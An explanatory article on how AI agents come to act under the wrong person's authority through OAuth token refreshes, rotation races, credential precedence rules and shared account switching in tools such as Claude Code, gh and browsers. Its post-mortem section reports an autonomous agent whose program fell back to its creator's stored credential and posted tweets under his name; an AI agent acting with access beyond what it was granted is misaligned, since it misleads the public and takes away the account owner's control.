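# Tracking whose authority an AI agent acts under across token refreshes and account switches

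## How an agent comes to hold someone's authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a mailbox, editing a file or submitting a form, and ordinary software called the harness carries them out. The harness stores credentials, runs the tools the model calls and sends requests over the network. Nearly every useful action involves somebody's account, so the harness needs proof that the owner has agreed. On the web, that proof usually comes through OAuth, a family of standards that let a person allow one program to use part of their access to another.

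OAuth replaced the practice of users giving applications their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with that practice. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and gained far more access than it needed. The user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. Under OAuth, the application gets its own credential, with limited access and a limited lifetime. The 2012 framework is still the standard in force. Its successor, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), merges it with later security fixes and was still a draft in September 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that agents use to call outside tools and data sources, already builds on that draft.

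Suppose Alice wants an agent to file her expenses in her employer's expenses service. Giving the agent access involves four parties. Alice is the resource owner, the party able to grant access. The expenses service is the resource server. An authorization server checks who Alice is and issues the credentials; it may be part of the expenses service or a separate company login system. The client is the program that makes requests with her permission, which in an agent is the harness. OpenAI's *Authentication*, a guide for developers who connect tools to its products, assigns the client role to the host application, such as ChatGPT or Codex. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the online identity standards body OpenID Foundation, likewise treats an agent that calls outside services as a client application, subject to the same rules as any other.

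### The first authorization

The harness begins by opening a link to the authorization server in Alice's browser. The link contains the harness's client identifier, the address the browser should return to, and the scope, which lists the permissions the harness is requesting, such as reading receipts or submitting claims. It also contains a code challenge, which is a hash of a random secret that the harness has just generated and keeps private.

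The authorization server now has to establish who is using the browser. Hardt doesn't specify a method but mentions password logins and session cookies, the small records a site uses to recognise an earlier login. If the browser still has an open session for a different account, the server can attach the grant to that account without anyone typing a name.

The consent screen then shows Alice which application is requesting which permissions. If she approves, the authorization server sends the browser back to the harness with an authorization code. The code works only once, and its recommended maximum lifetime is ten minutes. The harness then contacts the authorization server directly and presents the code together with its original secret. The server hashes the secret and compares the result with the earlier challenge to confirm that the program redeeming the code is the one that asked for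 it. It then issues an access token, a short-lived credential that the harness sends with each request. Often it also issues a longer-lived refresh token, which the harness can trade for new access tokens without asking Alice again.

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion to Hardt's standard, shows a typical reply from the authorization server. The reply contains an access token, its type, a lifetime of 3,600 seconds and a refresh token. By design, none of these fields identifies Alice. Hardt and colleagues describe OAuth as a protocol for authorization, not authentication, and their rules say a client must not expect to be able to parse an access token. They also include "delegated accounts" among the login details a client doesn't need to know. So a harness can complete the procedure correctly and still have no record of whose account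 it can now access. To get that record, it needs something more, such as OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that adds a verifiable login.

From here on, the harness attaches the access token to its requests. MCP requires this for every HTTP request, even within one session. If the harness sends a different token with the second call than with the first, the second call uses the new token's authority, and the session can continue without interruption.

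The usual access token is a bearer token. Jones and Hardt define it as a token that any party in possession of it can use in every way that any other holder can, without proving control of a cryptographic key. A service that receives Alice's token therefore cannot tell whether it came from her harness, another program on her machine, or a thief. Most of the security literature focuses on theft, but mistakes are at least as important for an agent's identity, because a harness that loads the wrong bearer token from disk by mistake can still use it. Hardt and colleagues recommend, but do not require, sender-constrained tokens, which work only for the holder of a particular key.

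The model usually has no part in this. It asks for an action by name, say "submit claim", with an amount and a date. The harness finds a token, sends the request and returns the result to the model as text. A freeCodeCamp tutorial on connecting an agent to Slack and GitHub recommends this arrangement because a token that never enters the conversation cannot leak into an answer or a log, or reach an attacker who has planted instructions in a document. Anthropic's hosted agents separate the model from the tokens further. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, by hi120ki, explains that the tokens sit in a vault, and a separate proxy fetches them for the session and makes the outside request. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a common design without this separation, in which the agent and the code it runs share a container with the credentials, so a model with a command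 line could read them.

Keeping tokens away from the model is sound practice, but it also hides any switch of tokens from it. If the harness submits the next claim under someone else's account, the model may get back the same "claim received" message as before.

Some tools don't use a consent screen. An MCP server can run as a local process on the user's machine and exchange messages with the harness over standard input and output. For such servers, the MCP specification advises against OAuth and says they should take credentials from the environment, which in practice often means environment variables. Whoever set those variables chose whose authority the tool would use, perhaps months before the task began.

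### Principal, subject, actor and issuer

The principal is the person or organisation whose authority an action uses. When the agent files a claim with the token that Alice granted, the principal is Alice. OAuth also lets a program log in with its own credentials, without a user (the client credentials grant), and then the principal is normally the organisation that runs the program. South points out that one agent may alternate between working on its own behalf and working for a user, so the principal must be identified for each action rather than once for the agent. The same applies to an agent that serves a whole team in a shared chat channel, because each request still uses a particular credential. South finds no widely used protocol for this situation.

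The other three terms describe what a token records. The subject is the party the token is about, usually the user when access is delegated, and the "sub" field identifies that party. The actor is the party using the subject's authority, here the agent, and the "act" field identifies it in tokens that record one. The issuer is the authorization server that created the token, and the "iss" field holds the server's address. A subject identifier has meaning only together with its issuer. User 1042 in the company's login system and user 1042 in a test system may be different people, so comparing subjects alone can produce a false match. Many tokens are opaque strings with no readable fields, so only the authorization server, or a service that queries it, can determine what they represent.

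Whose authority an agent uses is a separate question from which agent is running, though the two are easy to confuse. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, distinguishes the identity of the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the delegated authority that traces back to a person or organisation. A system can verify the first three correctly and still act under the wrong person's authority, for example when filing expenses.

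Even with the right principal, a service may or may not be able to see that an agent is involved. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, call it impersonation when the agent acts with a credential that identifies only the user, so that the service is, as far as it can tell, dealing with Alice. In delegation the agent keeps an identity of its own and the token or request makes explicit that it is acting for her. Alice's authority is in use either way. What differs is the trace: after impersonation, a log cannot distinguish the claims that Alice typed from the claims that her agent sent. (Jones and colleagues apply the word "principal" to both parties, the agent included. The narrower sense used here keeps the owner of the authority apart from whoever does the work.)

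Impersonation is common. South reports that agents often act indistinguishably from their users. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secrets that a service accepts from any program that presents them. A shared key makes authority harder to track than a borrowed login does, because it may not identify any one person.

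### One night and five kinds of change

Alice starts her agent at 22:00 and goes to bed. The agent has to read the receipts in her work mailbox and file her expenses by 06:00. Each access token lasts one hour, so the agent will need at least eight, the first from Alice's evening login and the rest from renewals while she sleeps. The machine also holds the login for her personal account and a test credential that a colleague left after trying out the expenses service. Both still work. The principal for the task is Alice in her role as an employee, and nobody will be awake to answer a consent screen. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, a commentary on the protocol's July 2026 revision, Tabata (2026) observes that agents may keep running long after the user's first interaction, which makes refresh tokens and later requests for extra permissions more important than in ordinary web applications.

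At 23:00 the first access token expires, and the harness uses the refresh token to get a new one. If all goes as designed, the new token is a different string with the same subject and issuer and the same or narrower permissions, and the principal is still Alice. Routine renewal deserves attention only because it is a credential event, a moment when the harness handles credentials and could end up with the wrong one.

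Permissions can change while the account stays the same. Suppose that at 00:20 the agent reaches a claim that needs a manager's cost code, and its token does not cover looking one up. The service refuses with the error "insufficient_scope". Under the Model Context Protocol, a client that acts for a user should then attempt a step-up authorization, requesting a new token that combines the permissions it had requested before with the missing ones. Normally the principal stays the same and the agent can do more in her name. But the step-up can lead back through the browser, and if the session open there belongs to another account, the agent can end up with a token for that account. On this night the step-up would more likely wait, since Alice is asleep.

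The principal changes when the agent switches to an account that carries someone else's authority. Suppose the 02:00 renewal fails and the harness is written to try the next credential it can find. If that is the colleague's test credential, the agent submits every later claim under the colleague's authority, without the colleague's knowledge and without Alice having asked for it. Switching to Alice's personal account also changes the principal, though less obviously, because the human being is the same. This is probably the change that people are most inclined to accept without question. The work account carries authority that her employer has lent her and can take back, while the personal account carries only her own. Any work receipts that the agent saves in her personal account have left the employer's control.

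The agent may also hand the receipts to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts for part of the job. This changes the actor, but Alice remains the principal as long as the sub-agent works with authority she granted. South warns, however, that such chains lack clear mechanisms for narrowing permissions at each step. If the sub-agent instead logs in with a service account that belongs to the team that built it, the account changes too, and the team's organisation becomes the principal for whatever the sub-agent does.

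Finally, Alice's authority can end before her token expires. Suppose her employer withdraws her right to file claims at 03:10, ten minutes after a renewal. Hardt and colleagues explain that in OAuth the authorization server evaluates its policies only when it creates an access token, and that a service needs only to validate the token if the authorized access is represented in it. Unless the service checks the token with the authorization server, it can keep accepting claims until the token expires at 04:00. A check that compares names would pass, because the token's subject is still Alice and no other principal has replaced her. Any claims the agent files in her name during those fifty minutes are filed without anyone's authority.

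## What a token refresh preserves and how it fails

At 23:00 Alice's agent needs a new access token, so the harness sends its refresh token to the authorization server to get one. Neither the request nor the reply contains Alice's name. A correct refresh still keeps her as the principal, because the server uses the refresh token to look up the approval it recorded from her at 22:00. When a refresh goes wrong, the agent usually loses access. It ends up in someone else's account only if something besides the refresh goes wrong, typically in the harness's token storage.

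### The request and the reply

Hardt's 2012 framework defines three fields for a refresh request. The "grant_type" field is always "refresh_token", which marks the request as a refresh. The "refresh_token" field contains the refresh token, and the optional "scope" field lists the permissions the harness wants in the new access token. A client with its own credentials, such as a secret shared with the server, must also authenticate itself. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to add a "resource" field with the address of the MCP server where it intends to use the token.

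None of these fields names a user, so the harness can request the wrong person's access only by sending that person's refresh token. The authorization server records which client each refresh token belongs to, and it must check that record whenever the client can prove its identity. This check helps against a thief who tries a stolen token in a different application, but it doesn't catch a mix-up inside one harness. If Alice and her colleague logged in through the same program, their refresh tokens belong to the same client and both pass.

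When the harness refreshes a token, it must not request any permission that the resource owner did not originally grant. If it leaves out the scope field, the server treats the request as one for the scope originally granted. For example, if Alice never approved looking up cost codes, no refresh will give the agent that permission.

A refresh can, however, give the agent more than its current access token allows. The draft *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope* (Parecki, July 2026) describes a user who approves reading a profile, reading payments and making payments. The server first issues an access token for the profile only, together with a refresh token that covers all three. The client currently has no reliable way to discover what the refresh token covers, so it has to request more access and risk refusal, or send the user through a new authorization. The draft would add a "refresh_token_scope"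 field to the server's reply that lists this scope. With that field, if Alice had approved cost-code lookups at 22:00, the harness could see that and obtain an access token for them at 00:20 while she slept.

The server's reply has the same standard fields as the reply to the first authorization, and again none of them identifies the user. The optional "refresh_token" field contains a replacement refresh token. The server may leave out the "scope" field only if it granted exactly what the client requested. It may also add other fields, but Hardt requires clients to ignore any they don't recognise. A reply for Alice and a reply for her colleague can therefore be identical except for their random-looking token strings, which change at every refresh anyway.

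### What an ID token adds

OpenID Connect can supply the missing name. Its ID token is a signed statement about a login that includes an issuer, a subject and an audience (the client the statement is meant for). If a server returns an ID token on refresh, the OpenID Foundation requires the issuer, subject and audience to match those in the ID token from the original login. The time of issue must be new, but the "auth_time" field, if present, must still give the time of the original login. An ID token from a 02:00 refresh would identify Alice and could show that she last logged in at 22:00, so the harness could tell a renewal from a fresh login.

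The published OpenID Connect rule lets the server leave the ID token out of a refresh reply, though. The OpenID Foundation's sample refresh reply has none and looks just like a plain OAuth reply. During drafting, an issue titled *Standard - 3.2.1 Refreshing Token should not return id_token* proposed always leaving the ID token out, because the user is typically absent and has no login session for it to describe.

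Even when the ID token arrives, the rule only ties it to the login that the refresh token came from, and that login may have nothing to do with the task. If the harness sends the colleague's refresh token by mistake, a correct server follows the rule and returns an ID token with the colleague's subject. To catch the error, the harness needs its own record of the expected identity, here Alice's issuer and subject, and has to compare the new ID token against it.

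### Getting a refresh token at all

An agent that works overnight needs a refresh token, but plain OAuth has no standard way to request one and leaves the decision to the authorization server. Servers that follow the OpenID Connect convention let a client request one by adding "offline_access" to its scopes, and some of them issue refresh tokens only on that request. Dawson (2026), in *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance*, reports that major MCP clients, including Cursor, Claude and VS Code, were not requesting this scope because they could not tell whether a given server supported or expected it.

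Dawson's proposal, SEP-2207, became part of the July 2026 revision of MCP. A client that uses refresh tokens should declare support for them in the metadata it gives the authorization server. It may also request the "offline_access" scope if the authorization server lists it as supported, but it must not assume that it will receive a refresh token. MCP servers should not list "offline_access" among the scopes they require, since a tool needs only a valid access token.

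For this scope, the OpenID Foundation requires the authorization server to obtain the user's consent to access that continues while they are away. Previously saved consent is not always enough. Alice should therefore get a chance at 22:00 to decide whether the agent may keep working after she goes to bed.

Without a refresh token, the harness has to start authorization over when the first access token expires. The IETF publishes the OAuth standards, and its *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* lets such a client repeat the authorization code procedure. It notes that the server may use cookies to make this easier for the user. This is riskier for an agent's identity than using a refresh token, because the browser may be logged in to another account. Dawson was mainly concerned about users having to log in too often, but the guidance also removes some occasions for the principal to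 change.

### Rotation and reuse detection

A refresh token is worth stealing because it can be used to get new access tokens for as long as it remains valid. Public clients are programs that cannot keep a secret of their own, such as an application installed on Alice's laptop. For these clients, the IETF requires the authorization server either to bind the refresh token to a cryptographic key held by the client or to use refresh token rotation.

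With rotation, each refresh token works once. With every refresh, the server issues a replacement, invalidates the old token and records the link between them. Suppose Alice's login produces refresh token R1, and a thief copies it at 22:30. Whichever of the thief and the harness refreshes first receives the replacement, R2, and the other later presents the used R1. If the thief is first, the harness presents R1 at 23:00.

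In both cases the server receives R1 a second time and cannot tell who sent it. Either Alice or the thief could hold R2, the active token, so the server revokes it along with the whole line of refresh tokens that began with Alice's login. The IETF accepts that the legitimate client must then go back to the user for a new authorization.

Rotation is already in use for agents. Aembit's *Refresh token support for MCP authorization flows* (April 2026) announced single-use refresh tokens for the company's MCP authorization server. It also announced a setting for an absolute lifetime, after which no refresh token from the same login works.

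### How two honest processes look like a theft

Rotation requires the client to always have the latest refresh token, which is easy to ensure with one process but surprisingly hard with two. Suppose Alice's harness runs one process that files claims and another that checks the status of filed claims. The two processes share a token file. The renewals at 23:00 and midnight succeeded, so by 00:58 the file contains the third refresh token, R3.

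| Time | What happens | Refresh token that works |
|---|---|---|
| 00:58 | The status checker starts and loads R3 into memory. | R3 |
| 01:00 | The access token expires. The filing process sends R3, receives R4 and writes it to the file. | R4 |
| 01:01 | The expenses service rejects the status checker's old access token. The status checker sends R3 from memory. The authorization server detects the reuse, answers "invalid_grant" and revokes R4. | none |
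| 01:02–01:59 | The filing process keeps filing claims with the access token it received at 01:00. | none |
| 02:00 | That access token expires. The filing process sends R4 and gets "invalid_grant". | none |

The filing process fails an hour after the event that caused the failure, and its log contains nothing unusual before 02:00. (Some servers may also cancel the access token at 01:01, which would make the process fail sooner.) Alice was the principal for every claim before the failure. The harness can then stop or fall back to another credential, such as the colleague's test credential, which is still on the machine.

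The error code doesn't help much with that decision. Hardt defines "invalid_grant" to cover a refresh token that is invalid, expired, revoked or issued to another client. The filing process gets the same error whether it lost a race to refresh the token, a thief used the token, the token expired or Alice's employer withdrew her access.

Agents probably make such races more common. In *Announcing CIMD support for MCP Client registration*, Scalekit argues that sub-agents make a rare race routine, because many workers hold the same user's credential and contact the same provider at once. The company also warns that when a token expires during an unattended run, the run often continues despite the failed calls, and nobody notices until the output is wrong. Scalekit sells token management and gives no failure rates there, but the mechanism is sound, because each extra process with its own copy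 of a refresh token could send an old one.

### Preventing the race and recovering from it

The simplest remedy is to let only one process hold and refresh the rotating credential. Aident's *Claude Code MCP Unauthorized?* recommends this when logins keep failing after a second long-running process starts. The other processes request access tokens from that process and never handle the refresh token.

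If several processes must be able to refresh, they need a lock, which only one of them can hold at a time. Pleo, a company that makes expense software, advises developers to combine a lock with an atomic update of both tokens, so that no process reads a new access token alongside an old refresh token. *Token refresh race condition*, an anonymous engineering guide, adds that a process must also read the stored token again after it gets the lock, because the previous holder may have just replaced it. With that step, the status checker at 01:01 would have found R4 and a fresh access token in the file, and would not have needed to refresh.

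WorkOS's *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026) recommends a conditional write over a lock shared between servers. In a conditional write, a process saves its new tokens only if the store still contains the refresh token it started from. This keeps a slow process from overwriting newer tokens with older ones. But the check happens after the refresh request has been sent, so two processes may still send the same refresh token. With a strict server, the harness must also prevent the second request.

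A process that receives "invalid_grant" can reread the store before giving up. If the store contains a newer refresh token than the one it sent, another process probably refreshed first, and the newer token may work. If the token is unchanged, the harness needs a new authorization. How often rereading helps depends on the server. A strict server has already revoked the newer token, while others tolerate reuse of the old one for a short time. A contributor to *OAuth rotating tokens*, a thread on Atlassian's developer forum, gives Atlassian's reuse interval as ten minutes, which would have allowed the status checker's mistake at 01:01. That interval would also let a thief use a stolen token within the same ten minutes.

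That thread also describes a smaller problem. The response to a refresh may not include a new refresh token, and a harness that overwrites the old one with the empty value can't refresh again. The harness should keep the old token in that case.

Reading the store again also risks mixing up accounts, because it assumes that a newer token there belongs to the same account. That may be false on a machine where people switch accounts.

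### A home-made switcher for two Claude accounts

In April 2026, the developer nihal111 (2026) described what happened to a tool for switching between two Claude accounts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stored the active login in the Keychain, the password store built into macOS. The switcher saved a copy of each account's tokens on disk and changed accounts by putting the other account's copy in the Keychain.

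The switcher worked for a day. The next morning both accounts failed with "invalid_grant", although the developer had changed nothing overnight. Claude's refresh tokens were single-use, and other Claude processes were still running: an MCP server, an editor extension, perhaps a forgotten terminal window. Each time one of them refreshed the active login, it put a new token in the Keychain and left the switcher's copy on disk out of date. When the switcher later sent the old copy, the authorization server rejected it.

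A fuller account by nihal111 lists four ways in which a saved refresh token had stopped working or could stop working: another process could replace it, the user could log out and log in to a different account, two processes could race, or the token could pass its lifetime of about seven days. Each ended in lost access, and none put the developer in the wrong account.

The risk of using the wrong account arose elsewhere in the system. Claude Code read the Keychain on each call, so after a swap its next call used the new account's token without interruption. Its status command, however, read a separate file that Claude Code had written earlier, so it could still report the old account. To find out whose token was active, the switcher had to send it to Anthropic's server and read the email address in the reply. The developer wanted this switch, but any other Claude process using the same Keychain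 entry would presumably have moved to the new account too, even in the middle of a task begun under the old one.

To fix this, the developer made the switcher copy the Keychain's current tokens back to disk every few minutes. This alone could have mixed up accounts. If someone had logged in to account B by hand while the switcher still had account A marked as active, the switcher would have saved B's tokens under A's name, and a later switch to A would have activated B. The developer therefore made the switcher check before each save that the account was still the same. Comparing tokens would not have worked, because rotation changes them even when the account stays the same.

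In a later rewrite, nihal111 reports spending four days with an AI coding agent adding retries, cooldowns, quarantines and other safeguards, while account switching kept failing. The lasting fix was to stop refreshing tokens from the switcher and leave that to Claude Code. Removing the refresh call and the code built around it deleted about 1,600 lines.

The final design had to accept a weaker identity check for idle accounts. The server can confirm whose access token it is only while the token works, and the token of an account that has been idle for hours has usually expired. Refreshing the token just to identify its owner would bring back the original problem, so the switcher relied on the email address and account identifier saved with the tokens, and the switch went ahead either way. A harness that loads an old credential can also trust the saved account details temporarily, or it can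 refresh first and check the identity before it lets the agent act. Refreshing first is safer, provided no other process refreshes the same credential.

### Merged accounts and overwritten stores

The switcher is one developer's experience, but other reports describe the same loss of access. In *Claude integration in Xcode 26.4 results in 401 after some time*, a user on Apple's developer forum describes a Claude login that worked at first, then failed with an expired-token error after Xcode, Apple's programming environment, had been open for about a day. Restarting Xcode didn't help, and only logging out and back in did. Such reports show that refresh often fails by losing access, but they are weak evidence that actions in the wrong account are rare, because people notice an error message more readily than a successful action in the wrong account.

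Account merging is a harder test because it changes the user record behind a token but not the token itself. *Problem using 1st refresh token after user account is linked*, a post on the forum of the login provider Auth0, describes an application that automatically linked accounts with the same email address. When a mobile app then used a refresh token it had received before the linking, the server returned an "invalid_grant" error with the message that the token "was generated for a user who doesn't exist anymore". The app lost its access and did not gain access to the merged account.

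After a merge, another provider could let the old refresh token work for the combined account. An agent with access to one of Alice's accounts would then gain access to the other, which she never granted. If one was her work account and the other her personal account, the principal would change with no new login and no change to the harness's files. If the server returned an ID token with the surviving account's subject, it would break the OpenID Foundation's rule and the harness could detect the change, but a plain OAuth reply would have no ID token to check. The Auth0 case supports the view that refresh fails by losing access, but it is one user's report about one provider.

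Overwriting the credential store can change the principal even when every server behaves correctly. Suppose the colleague logs in to the expenses service on the shared machine at 01:30, and the program saves the new tokens in the slot that held Alice's. At 02:00 the harness reads the slot, finds a valid refresh token and sends it. The authorization server traces that token to the colleague's approval and returns an access token for the colleague's account. The refresh has preserved the principal of the token it received, and the agent files every later claim under the colleague's authority.

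## How the agent's own software picks the wrong account

An agent can act under the wrong account even when every credential on the machine is intact and correctly labelled. Alice's laptop may hold an API key from an old experiment as well as her two logins and the colleague's test credential. Before each request, the harness chooses one. It usually follows a fixed rule based on where credentials come from, such as using an environment variable over a saved login, regardless of whom the task is for.

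### Claude Code's order of precedence

Anthropic's Claude Code documentation lists seven credential sources in order of priority, and Claude Code uses the highest one it finds. That credential determines which account the agent's requests to the model run on, and therefore who pays for them. Separate rules determine which accounts the agent's tools use, such as GitHub or email accounts.

| Order | Source | Typical use |
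|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud provider credentials, if a variable selects Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry | A company that buys Claude through its cloud provider |
| 2 | The variable ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN | Requests that pass through a gateway or proxy |
| 3 | The variable ANTHROPIC_API_KEY | Direct access with a key from the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers |
| 4 | The output of a script named in the "apiKeyHelper" setting | Short-lived keys from a vault |
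| 5 | The variable CLAUDE_CODE_OAUTH_TOKEN | A one-year token for automated jobs |
| 6 | An Anthropic profile or federation credentials | Logins shared with Anthropic's "ant" command-line tool |
| 7 | The saved login from the "/login" command | The default for subscribers |

A login to a company's self-hosted Claude gateway stands outside the list and overrides all of it.

Suppose Alice has logged in with her employer's account, so her credential comes from the last source on the list. To try out a script, she stores an API key from her personal Console account in ANTHROPIC_API_KEY. When she next opens Claude Code in a terminal, it asks her once whether to use the key and remembers her answer. But a scheduled job that runs Claude Code in non-interactive mode, with the command "claude -p", always uses the key if it is present, without asking. The same command that ran on her employer's account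 yesterday therefore runs on her personal account tonight. If she removes the variable, the next run uses her employer's login again, unless a source higher on the list has a credential.

The account also depends on which version of the program Alice opens. Claude Desktop and Anthropic's cloud sessions ignore the API key variable, so she could see her work account in the desktop app while the terminal uses her personal key. If she runs "/login" while the variable CLAUDE_CODE_OAUTH_TOKEN is set, the current session switches to the new login, but the next session goes back to the token in the variable.

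The order mostly determines which credential Claude Code chooses first, not what it does after a failure. Anthropic warns that a key from a disabled organisation can cause authentication failures even for someone with an active subscription, so Claude Code evidently doesn't just move down the list until something works. An unattended session that outlives its saved login also stops making progress until someone signs in again. Alice may lose a night's work, but nothing is filed under another person's name. A profile created by an ordinary user login may be an exception. It ranks below a "working" saved login, which suggests that it can take over once the saved login stops working.

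### Directories, organisation limits and the status command

For people with two accounts, Anthropic recommends a separate configuration directory for each, selected at startup with the CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR variable. Each directory has its own settings, session history and saved login. On macOS it also has its own Keychain entry, so two sessions no longer share the single entry that nihal111's home-made switcher kept rewriting. But the directories separate only what Claude Code stores in them. An API key in the shell's environment takes precedence over the saved login in either directory. Console logins made without an API key are also still shared between directories, because Claude Code stores them elsewhere.

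An employer can go further by setting "forceLoginOrgUUID" to the identifier of its Anthropic organisation. Claude Code then refuses claude.ai logins to any other organisation, and exits at startup if the current claude.ai login belongs to one. It can't verify which organisation an API key in an environment variable belongs to, so it blocks those keys altogether.

Claude Code checks other credentials less thoroughly. For a Console login, the setting only preselects the organisation on the sign-in page, and Claude Code never checks which organisation the resulting credential belongs to. It doesn't check profiles either, and the command that generates one-year tokens can produce one for a different organisation. Even where the check works, it compares only organisations, so a colleague's login to the same company account would pass.

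The setting also doesn't affect the outside accounts that people connect to Claude. An employee could sign in to a personal Claude account and connect their work Gmail account, which would take company information outside the company's controls. Anthropic offers enterprises a separate restriction that prevents this for email domains they have verified.

Alice can type "/status" to see which credential Claude Code is using. If both a login and an API key are configured, the command marks the unused one. When a profile is active, it also shows the organisation and email address. This is useful before a long run, but somebody has to type the command, and it covers only the Anthropic account. An agent with the right Anthropic login can still post to Twitter or push code to GitHub as someone else.

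### The agent that posted from its creator's account

When a credential fails, some harnesses try another one. This caused an agent to tweet from its creator's personal account in March 2026. *When Your Agent Tweets from the Wrong Account* (Bob, 2026) is a post-mortem written in the voice of the agent, Bob, an autonomous AI agent that runs around the clock. Every thirty minutes, Bob's Twitter program read the timeline, reviewed mentions and posted approved tweets as @TimeToBuildBob.

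The program normally used an OAuth 2.0 access token that expired every two hours. Because refreshes sometimes failed, it also had a fallback credential from the older OAuth 1.0a standard, whose permanent tokens seemed ideal for the purpose. On 25 March the access token expired and the refresh failed. The program then took the fallback credential, which belonged to Bob's creator, Erik, from its configuration file. Twitter accepted it, and the loop continued.

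About two days passed before Erik noticed a reply he hadn't written and asked whether Bob had sent it from his account. Within five minutes, a session of the agent had found the cause, disabled the credential and stopped the loop. By then at least one tweet had gone out under Erik's name. The choice of account matters even though Erik runs the agent, because readers would take a reply from @ErikBjare as his own words rather than those of the bot that posts as @TimeToBuildBob.

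Three conditions had to coincide:

- **The wrong credential was in the file.** Erik's tokens were probably left over from early testing. They did no harm as long as the normal login worked.
- **The refresh failed.** With a token that needed renewing about twelve times a day, this was bound to happen at some point.
- **The program didn't check the account.** It tested whether it could log in, and never whether it had logged in as the right user.

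The program wrote the name @ErikBjare to its log, but nobody was reading the log. The stored token also identified the account, since it began with Erik's numeric user ID. Trying the fallback with the production credentials would have exposed the mismatch immediately, but nobody had done that either.

Bob treats the stored credential and the failed refresh as configuration problems and the missing check as the design flaw, and the fix was to add that check. Bob considers the fallback itself sound, which seems too generous. The program treated two credentials as interchangeable because both gave access to Twitter, although nothing ensured that they belonged to the same account. OAuth 1.0a was appealing because its credentials don't expire, but for the same reason a forgotten test credential still worked. A fallback that changed only the login method would have kept the loop running without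 the risk of using the wrong account.

The agent reported this single incident on its own blog, so it can't show how common the problem is. It does show that a failed refresh, which usually causes a loss of access, can instead lead to action in the wrong account. The program had no error to report because its second login had succeeded.

### One current account for the whole machine

An agent's software can pick the wrong account even when nothing has failed. Coding agents do much of their work through command-line tools, and many of these tools keep one "current account" for the whole machine. The best-documented example is `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. GitHub (2023) announced in December 2023 that `gh` could keep several accounts for the same host. Until then, each new login had replaced the previous one. Now `gh` communicates with GitHub through whichever account is marked active,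 and the command `gh auth switch` changes the active account.

All terminals share this setting. Suppose Alice's agent is preparing a code change in one terminal under her work account. In another terminal, she switches gh to her personal account to fix something in a hobby project. The agent's next gh command uses the personal account, although nothing in the agent's terminal or conversation has changed. The tutorial *GitHub Multi-Account Switching* warns that the switch applies to the whole machine, not to one repository or directory.

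The switch can also affect git, the program that records and uploads code. Squad's *Cross-organization authentication*, a guide for people who run teams of coding agents, describes a setup in which git gets its credentials from gh and so uses gh's active account. The author name on a commit comes from git's own configuration, so a commit can carry Alice's work name even though her personal account uploaded it.

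If the personal account has no access to the work repository, GitHub refuses the request and the agent at least gets an error. If both accounts have access, the upload succeeds and nothing looks wrong. Complaints about this kind of switching therefore probably overrepresent the harmless cases, where the request fails. In *Fly auth does not maintain authenticated login*, a user of the cloud host Fly describes a command-line tool that kept switching silently between two accounts. The user noticed because commands failed with messages such as "No such organization". If both accounts had contained an application with the same name, there might have been no error message.

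Cluster tools have the same design, but a mistake can do more harm. Kubectl, the standard program for controlling Kubernetes clusters, stores a "current context" that combines a cluster with a user. Switching from a test context to a production context changes both where the agent's next command runs and the identity it runs under. Google Cloud's gcloud program similarly keeps one active configuration, which includes an account and a project.

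GitHub's developers considered having gh choose an account from the directory or the repository's address, but GitHub left this out of the 2023 release. In practice, people pin the account themselves. *Quick Tip*, a post on using several GitHub accounts, points to the environment variable GH_TOKEN, which takes precedence when gh looks for a credential. A program receives its environment variables when it starts, so a later account switch in another terminal doesn't alter them. The precedence that let Alice's forgotten API key override her employer's login can also protect a long task if the harness sets the variable deliberately and only for that task.

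Tessl's guide for coding agents advises against changing the global gh login in the middle of a session, because the change affects all processes and can break agents running in parallel. An agent that switches the login to correct its own account can put another agent in the wrong one. The guide recommends extracting the token for a named account at the moment of use instead. Squad's advice to check the active account before starting agents helps less, because the account can change afterwards.

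The evidence that agents pick the wrong account this way consists mainly of such warnings, and the incidents described in detail involve human users. The mechanism is the same whoever types the command. But a person who has just switched accounts may remember doing so, while an agent in another terminal has no memory of the switch.

### The account that the browser is using

A browser agent often has no credential of its own to select. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes an extension that clicks links, types and fills out forms with the user's existing logins. The site determines the account from the browser's cookies. Anthropic recommends the extension for internal dashboards, older systems and vendor portals that have no direct connection to Claude.

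When two accounts are signed in, the site may choose the wrong one for the task. Google's *Sign in to multiple accounts at once* says that Google sometimes can't tell which account a person is using, for instance after they open a new browser window. It may then apply settings from the default account, which is often the one signed in to first. The page discusses settings such as activity history and ad personalisation, not misdirected email, but an agent that opens a new window to start a task creates the same ambiguity. If Alice signed in to her personal account first, the agent shouldn't assume that a calendar page belongs to her employer.

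Chrome profiles offer a stronger separation, because each has its own cookies and logins. But if the agent connects to the wrong profile, every login would change at once, from email to the expenses service. Trail of Bits, a security company, notes in its troubleshooting advice for Claude in Chrome that an extension installed in several profiles starts a separate connecting program in each, which can cause confusion. It recommends enabling the extension in only one profile.

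Products differ on whether agents should share logins. In *Grok Bot*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, manolito_nora complained that each bot's browser needed its own sign-in to Google. A staff member replied that a login through one bot should be available to the other bots on the same computer, and treated the separation as a bug. Sharing saves Alice from repeated logins, but when one bot signs in to a different account on a site, the others may switch to that account too.

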